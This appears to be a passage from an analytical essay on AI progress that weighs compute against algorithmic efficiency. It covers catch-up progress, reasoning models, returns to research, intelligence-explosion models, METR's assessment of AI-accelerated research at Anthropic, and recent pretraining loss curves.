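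Chinese companies probably have better access to American chips than the export rules suggest. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Dylan Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips that together draw more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China.

### Catching up with the frontier

V3 matched models that other companies had already built. *Catch-up progress* is the fall in the compute needed to match an existing model, and it can be much faster than progress at the frontier. A follower knows that the goal is achievable, can often copy published methods, and can train on text generated by the leading model. A company trying to build a model better than any that exists has fewer of these advantages. Consistent with this, Mertens and colleagues found that compute mattered most at the frontier and efficiency mattered most behind it.

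In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute estimated how quickly the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls. He took models released between 2023 and 2025 and chose several score levels on an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each level, he identified the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, then fitted a line to estimate how quickly that minimum fell. The median across levels was a 16-fold fall per year, and a weighted average was nearly 60-fold.

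Results for individual levels ranged from 2-fold to about 30,000-fold a year, so neither summary figure is reliable. Scher's overall estimate is about 20-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2-fold and 200-fold.

Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind objected that the method starts some of its trends from models such as Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3, whose developers are widely believed to have made up for inefficient methods by using a lot of compute. Scher removed both models and still got a median of 16-fold and an average of 44-fold, and Shah withdrew his claim that these models drove the result. Shah still thought the estimates were too high, partly because developers increasingly tune models to benchmarks. But he agreed that 3-fold a year, the rate measured for pretraining, was too low for catching up. His own forecast for the next year implied a fall of about 13-fold.

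Distillation may explain part of the speed. Scher counts distilled models because followers will use whatever models already exist. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a paper led by Anson Ho, leaves them out of its main analysis because their training compute is not fully counted, as with DistilBERT. Scher notes that the paper's results were similar when the team included distilled models, which suggests that distillation is not the whole explanation. But this test is weak because developers often don't disclose whether they used distillation. V3, for example, is hard to account for. DeepSeek acknowledges using an R1-series model, and Dylan Patel and colleagues believe that some of V3's data also came from OpenAI's models.

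Fast catch-up weakens laws that cover only models trained with more than a set amount of compute, because developers can soon reach the same capability while staying below the threshold. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that governments would have to keep lowering their thresholds, and that the approach would probably become unworkable if a single consumer chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

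One of Scher's checks also shows that a model trained with less compute can be more expensive to run. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after its Qwen2.5-72B, used about a tenth of the training compute and scored higher. But it was more expensive to run because it is a reasoning model and writes much longer answers.

### How to classify reasoning models

OpenAI released the first prominent reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and DeepSeek followed with R1 four months later.

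DeepSeek first made an experimental version, R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning directly to V3's base model. The model attempted problems whose answers a program could check, for instance by comparing numbers or running code, and training made it more likely to repeat the kinds of attempts that succeeded. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated) explains that this required no human-written examples of reasoning. R1-Zero reasoned well, but its reasoning was hard to read and mixed Chinese with English.

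*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a longer procedure to fix this. DeepSeek began with a few thousand readable examples and then repeated the reinforcement learning. Next it fine-tuned the model on about 800,000 samples, including the best of the model's own answers. It finished with a second round of reinforcement learning to make R1 more helpful and less harmful.

R1's gains look algorithmic because the recipe was new, but the recipe works by using compute. The model must generate many attempts during training, and afterwards it generates a long chain of reasoning for every user. Amodei thought turning V3 into R1 had probably been very cheap, because this kind of training was so new that spending $1 million instead of $100,000 could bring huge gains. He expected that to change quickly as companies scaled it up. Dylan Patel and colleagues agreed early gains came cheaply, but thought R1 must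 have needed considerable compute, especially to generate its training data.

In *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, Anson Ho and Arden Berg (2025) estimated how much pretraining compute the gain was equivalent to. They fitted a curve of benchmark scores against pretraining compute for OpenAI's earlier models and used it to estimate how much compute an ordinary model would have needed to match o1. They then divided that by the compute of GPT-4o, the model on which o1 was probably based. On a set of difficult science questions, the compute-equivalent gain was about 9-fold, although o1 had probably taken less than 20% more training compute than GPT-4o. Across several benchmarks and pairs of models, their central estimate was about 10-fold, with a range from no gain to 100-fold.

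That would make reasoning about as large a gain as the transformer, at least on these tests. But the 10-fold figure counts only training compute, and reasoning models also use more compute each time they answer. To separate these effects, Ho and Berg looked at Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can answer with or without extended thinking. They assumed that it was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with added reasoning training. On that assumption, the training and the longer thinking contributed about equally, or roughly 3-fold each if the total is 10-fold. Extended thinking made the answers 10 to 20 times as long, so that part of the gain required more compute for every question.

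The same method does not work for R1. Comparing R1 with V3 understates what reasoning training added, because V3 had already learned from an earlier R1-series model. DeepSeek has also released too few models to fit a reliable curve.

The balance between method and compute also changed after the first reasoning models. OpenAI reported that o3 used ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning as its predecessor, o1. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) guesses that this accounts for most of the improvement between the two. The step from GPT-4o to o1 came largely from a new method, while the step from o1 to o3 probably came largely from using more compute on it. Like the transformer, reasoning training gave developers a better way to use additional compute.

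The same essay nevertheless attributes most of the progress between May 2023 and May 2025 to better algorithms. It argues that a model trained with GPT-4's compute and 2025 methods would not be much worse than o3. This is an informed guess, but GPT-5 offers some support. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* notes that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it focused on scaling up the post-training of a smaller model.

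Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for the effect of reasoning models in overall trends since 2023. On three of four measures (a general index of capabilities, the length of tasks models can complete, and a mathematics index), two straight lines fit the data best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast. A new method followed by rapid scaling would produce this pattern, but the contributions of the method and the scaling can't be separated using these trends, because developers adopted reasoning, expanded reinforcement learning and began using more compute per answer within the same few months.

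The fourth measure showed no acceleration. It tests models on unusual machine-learning problems, with five attempts and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that laboratories had not trained their models for these conditions. Its data also cover only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so a change would be hard to detect. The other three measures mostly test mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best.

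Reinforcement learning also depends on environments, which are practice tasks with automatic checks, and these are hard to classify as either compute or algorithms. Redwood Research suggests counting the cost of environments as training compute if models generate them. If a company pays large numbers of people to build environments by hand, it can keep buying more, as it can with chips, but the environments do not multiply the value of its compute as a better algorithm would.

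## Whether research can advance faster than compute

Until recently, people did nearly all the research that made AI more efficient, but AI systems now do a growing share of it. If better AI speeds up this research enough, efficiency could rise faster and faster even without more chips.

### The feedback loop

In a 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Carl Shulman described a feedback loop in AI research. Once an AI can do the work of an AI researcher, its developer can run many copies of it. The copies find more efficient ways to train and run models, so the same chips support more copies or smarter ones, which then do more research. But new ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which slows the loop.

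Tom Davidson built the loop into a quantitative model the same year. He assumed that AI can do a larger share of tasks as effective compute grows, and that it then speeds up research on both software and chips. In his model, AI that can do more work also earns more money, which persuades companies to spend more on chips. His central estimate was that it would take about three years to get from AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could do all of them.

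Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that a developer can put a better model to work on research almost immediately, whereas better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction. The debate has therefore centred on a *software-only intelligence explosion*, in which progress accelerates dramatically while the stock of chips stays the same.

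### Returns to research

Whether the loop speeds up depends on the *returns to research*, or r, the number of times efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Doubling all the research ever done makes AI about 2.8 times as efficient (2^1.5) if r is 1.5, but only about 1.6 times as efficient if r is 0.7.

Suppose AI does all the research, the amount of AI labour grows in proportion to efficiency, and nothing else limits progress. If C is the cumulative effort so far, efficiency is proportional to C^r, and so is the AIs' monthly effort. Doubling C then takes time proportional to C/C^r, or C^(1−r), so each doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before.

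Doublings speed up if r is above 1 and slow down if it is below 1. At r = 1.5, each doubling takes 0.71 times as long as the last, and at r = 0.7 it takes 1.23 times as long. For any r above 1, the formula implies infinitely many doublings in a finite time, so in practice something outside the formula would have to end the acceleration.

Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If research effort is proportional to the square root of the product of labour and experiment compute, then quadrupling labour while experiment compute stays fixed only doubles effort. Each doubling of cumulative effort then takes 2^(1−r/2) times as long as the last, so doublings get faster only if r is above 2, rather than above 1.

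| Time for each doubling of effort, in months | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 1.5, labour is the only limit | 12 | 8.5 | 6.0 | 4.2 |
| r = 0.7, labour is the only limit | 12 | 14.8 | 18.2 | 22.4 |
| r = 1.5, experiment compute fixed | 12 | 14.3 | 17.0 | 20.2 |

The best-known recent estimates fall between the two thresholds. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, cited by Chan and colleagues, found central values of r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI research, with substantial uncertainty. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed in that range and no other bottleneck appeared, the pace of progress after full automation would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. But if experiment compute counts as much as labour and stays fixed, every value in that range implies a slowdown.

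In his essay for Epoch AI, Ho points out that earlier estimates of r, some above 1 and some below, assumed that efficiency rises 3-fold a year. He now thinks 10-fold is closer. That change alone would roughly double the estimates, because r counts doublings and a 10-fold rise contains about twice as many as a 3-fold rise.

Using a single value of r also assumes that many weak researchers can substitute for one strong researcher. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that no number of first-year computer science students would match a leading AI researcher. He separates efficiency, the research output AI gets from each unit of compute on tasks it can already do, from capability, the share of research tasks it can do at all. In his model, an explosion needs returns above 1 on both. If only efficiency improves, the tasks AI can't do limit overall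 progress, and if only capability improves, the developer has to spread the same compute over more tasks.

Tadepalli estimated capability returns at 3.45 (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and efficiency returns at 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52). An explosion occurred in 49% of his simulations. That figure depends heavily on the disputed rate of efficiency progress. An explosion never occurred in the fifth of simulations with the slowest rates, but it occurred in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. The model covers only the compute used to run AI researchers, not the compute they would need for experiments and for training new models, so the 49% isn't an overall probability.

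### Compute as a bottleneck

There is little data on how far extra labour can make up for a lack of experiment compute. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses spending by OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, which measures how readily a company shifts from one to the other when their relative prices change. If the elasticity is above 1, labour can largely replace compute, but if it is below 1, a shortage of compute eventually stops extra labour from helping.

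Whitfill and Wu got opposite answers from two reasonable models. The first measured research compute as a simple quantity. Compute had become much cheaper relative to salaries, and laboratories had shifted their spending towards it, so the estimated elasticity of substitution between labour and compute was 2.58, and the two looked like good substitutes. The second model counted how many experiments a laboratory could run at close to the size of its largest models. Those experiments had become more expensive relative to salaries because the largest models had grown so fast. The elasticity in this model was about zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

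Neither result is strong evidence. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, one for each company in each year, and no direct data on research compute. They assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. As they acknowledge, this implies that the number of large experiments a laboratory could run never changed, so the second estimate could be badly wrong.

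Whether research can advance faster than compute depends on whether experiments have to grow along with the largest models. If researchers can predict how a method will perform at full size from tests at a thousandth of that size, they can run a thousand times as many tests with the same compute. But in Whitfill and Wu's model, a fixed advantage of this kind doesn't remove the compute bottleneck. To remove it, prediction from small tests would have to keep improving as models grew. Ho's Epoch AI essay quotes Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good at small scale but not at large scale.

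Training compute may be a second bottleneck. If much of the measured efficiency gain came from using a few scale-dependent innovations in ever larger training runs, as Gundlach and colleagues found, models that credit the whole gain to research effort overestimate r. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* estimates that, by Gundlach and colleagues' method, efficiency rose about 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 as training runs grew, but would have risen only 155-fold if they had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. At that fixed scale, efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of about every 7. Most of the 155-fold gain also comes from a single change, the switch to the transformer.

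This may understate the problem. Gundlach and colleagues treated the gain from mixture-of-experts models as a constant twofold, but Forethought cites two later studies in which the gain grew with compute, reaching 7-fold at 10²² FLOP in one and 20-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP in the other.

Automated researchers might still find innovations that help a great deal without larger training runs, although Ho suspects that these are hard to find, since people have had good reason to look for them. Better data and better reinforcement learning environments may also depend less on scale. Forethought also argues that scale dependence could make an explosion more likely. If each level of compute makes new innovations worth finding, an explosion that began when developers were training at 10³² FLOP could draw on many that would be useless today. The slow progress measured at 10¹⁸ FLOP would then be a poor guide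 to what is possible at much larger scales.

Ho concludes in the Epoch AI essay that the bottlenecks make a software-only explosion less likely but do not rule it out. He sees about a 15% chance of something as extreme as a 100,000-fold efficiency gain in a year.

### A faster year at Anthropic

In November 2026 METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, based on unusually deep access to the company. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR's investigators found Anthropic's capabilities had advanced about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the year before. They measured this with AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. They thought several things might have started the acceleration, but that AI automation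 was probably the large majority of the reason it had lasted.

Outsiders cannot check that second finding because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, including its reasons for crediting AI, to avoid helping competitors. METR also reported that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

Cotra, the author of the biological anchors report, argues that if the overall pace doubles, researchers must have sped up by much more, because they control only part of what drives capabilities. Suppose training compute and efficiency had each been adding 0.5 orders of magnitude of effective compute a year. For the total to double from 1 to 2 while compute still adds 0.5, efficiency has to add 1.5, three times as much as before. If efficiency had already supplied two thirds of the total, it would have to grow 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses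 a range of 2 to 3 times to allow for other causes and for uncertainty about the doubling. She now works at METR, but she didn't work on the assessment or see the redacted material.

Cotra then assumes, as in the example with the higher threshold, that labour and experiment compute count equally. Doubling the rate of discovery without more experiment compute takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the pace takes more and more labour. She therefore suggests that the speed-up may now be about 10-fold, as if every researcher had ten days for each calendar day. She adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

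The 10-fold figure is close to the roughly 12-fold speed-up that Anthropic's staff report informally. The match is weak support, since the staff figure comes from people's impressions of their own work and the 10-fold figure from a chain of assumptions. The necessary speed-up is larger if labour and compute are poorer substitutes than she assumes, and if they are close to perfect complements, no amount of extra labour could have doubled the pace. So if METR is right that AI labour kept progress going at this rate, a strict experiment bottleneck is unlikely, at least at today's scale.

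The acceleration may also be smaller than it appears from a single trend line. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted the public points from METR's graph and found that they also fit a one-time jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. A jump from a larger model would come partly from compute. METR had argued against a jump alone, but not against a jump combined with a smaller acceleration.

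The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024. OpenAI's pace of progress on the public Epoch Capabilities Index roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's pace did not change then, but roughly doubled in late 2025. Nobody credited AI coding agents with the first acceleration, because the agents weren't yet good enough. If AI-assisted research had caused a second acceleration, the frontier might now be moving four times as fast as before 2024. Instead, each laboratory seems to have had one doubling, and large-scale reasoning training might have caused both.

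This account explains the size of the change without a feedback loop. The timing is a problem, however, because Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model with extended thinking, in early 2025. The account therefore holds only if Anthropic did not substantially expand this training until later. METR's unpublished evidence may settle the point, but readers cannot tell whether it does.

### The break in OpenAI's loss

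Reasoning training happens after pretraining, so it cannot directly explain a faster fall in pretraining loss. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the losses of 13 OpenAI base models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same collection of the company's own code. This loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability a model gave to each correct next token (Raschka 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*).

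Cotra, Denain and Cunningham's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to pretraining loss over time. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. This means the typical probability that a model gave to the correct token rose by about 2% a year before the change and about 17% a year after it. With other ways of fitting the trend, the later decline in loss is about four to ten times as fast as the earlier one, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

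AI-assisted research is one possible cause, since laboratories were handing much more work to AI in this period. Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. But if OpenAI was at a similar stage, AI was doing little research on its own when the break began. AI was already writing a large share of the code by then, so it may still have helped people work faster.

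gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, thinks in *gw's Shortform* that ordinary human research and a return to scaling are the default explanation for OpenAI's progress. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Then, around March 2026, it produced a model with the internal name Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. In gw's account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the improvements it had accumulated, and then used its stock of chips for a few larger training runs. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 would have been long enough for this, since outsiders estimate that the largest runs take three or four months.

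The earlier part of the record supports this explanation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, except in the larger GPT-4.5. After such a pause, any recovery looks like a sharp acceleration. If gw is right, the fall in loss should slow as OpenAI uses up its delayed improvements and spare chips, though AI-assisted research could keep it going for longer.

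To tell whether the break comes from better methods or more compute, we would need to know each model's training compute, which OpenAI has not published. Raschka asks for the same graph with training FLOP in place of dates. If the new models lie on the old curve in that graph, more compute explains the break. If they lie well below it, OpenAI has found better methods or data, though the graph would not show whether people or AI found them.

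The measurements also have problems. OpenAI acknowledges that the test collection is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the graph is an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts this. OpenAI also changed how its models split text into tokens when it released GPT-4o in 2024. If the figures don't correct for that, they may make progress before 2026 look slower than it was, because longer tokens are harder to predict. The change came too early to produce a break in 2026 itself.

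### Anthropic's curve and what loss misses

*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve on 4 December 2026, covering Claude 1 through its latest internal models. Each company measures loss on its own data, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. Techkoll reports METR's view that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but that the change is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. That fits gw's explanation for the size of the break in OpenAI's curve. But a pause at OpenAI cannot explain faster progress at Anthropic, so some of the acceleration may have a cause common to both companies.

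Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, was responding to a proposal by Pachocki that laboratories adopt common limits based on loss and other measures, and not cross each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but a poor basis for a limit, because it leaves out reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives the figures he used for OpenAI's models:

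| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score (AECI) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, yet their scores differ by 22 points. GPT-4.5 has a much lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly equal losses, but their scores rose from 130 to 140.

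According to oaoage, Kaplan also objected that a laboratory could change its loss by altering its training or the test format, and that a limit would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports a further objection from Anthropic that laboratories held back by a limit could use the time to find better training methods.

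The gap between loss and capability also appears in the broader trends. Techkoll reports that neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's index shows a break like the one in OpenAI's loss. In a research note of 5 December, Megan Kinniment and two colleagues at METR suggested a reason. Models also differ in how well they use long answers to work through a problem, and progress in that skill can raise benchmark scores while loss barely changes. OpenAI may have relied more on improving this skill before 2026 and more on better base models afterwards. If so, its overall progress accelerated much less in February 2026 than its loss curve suggests.
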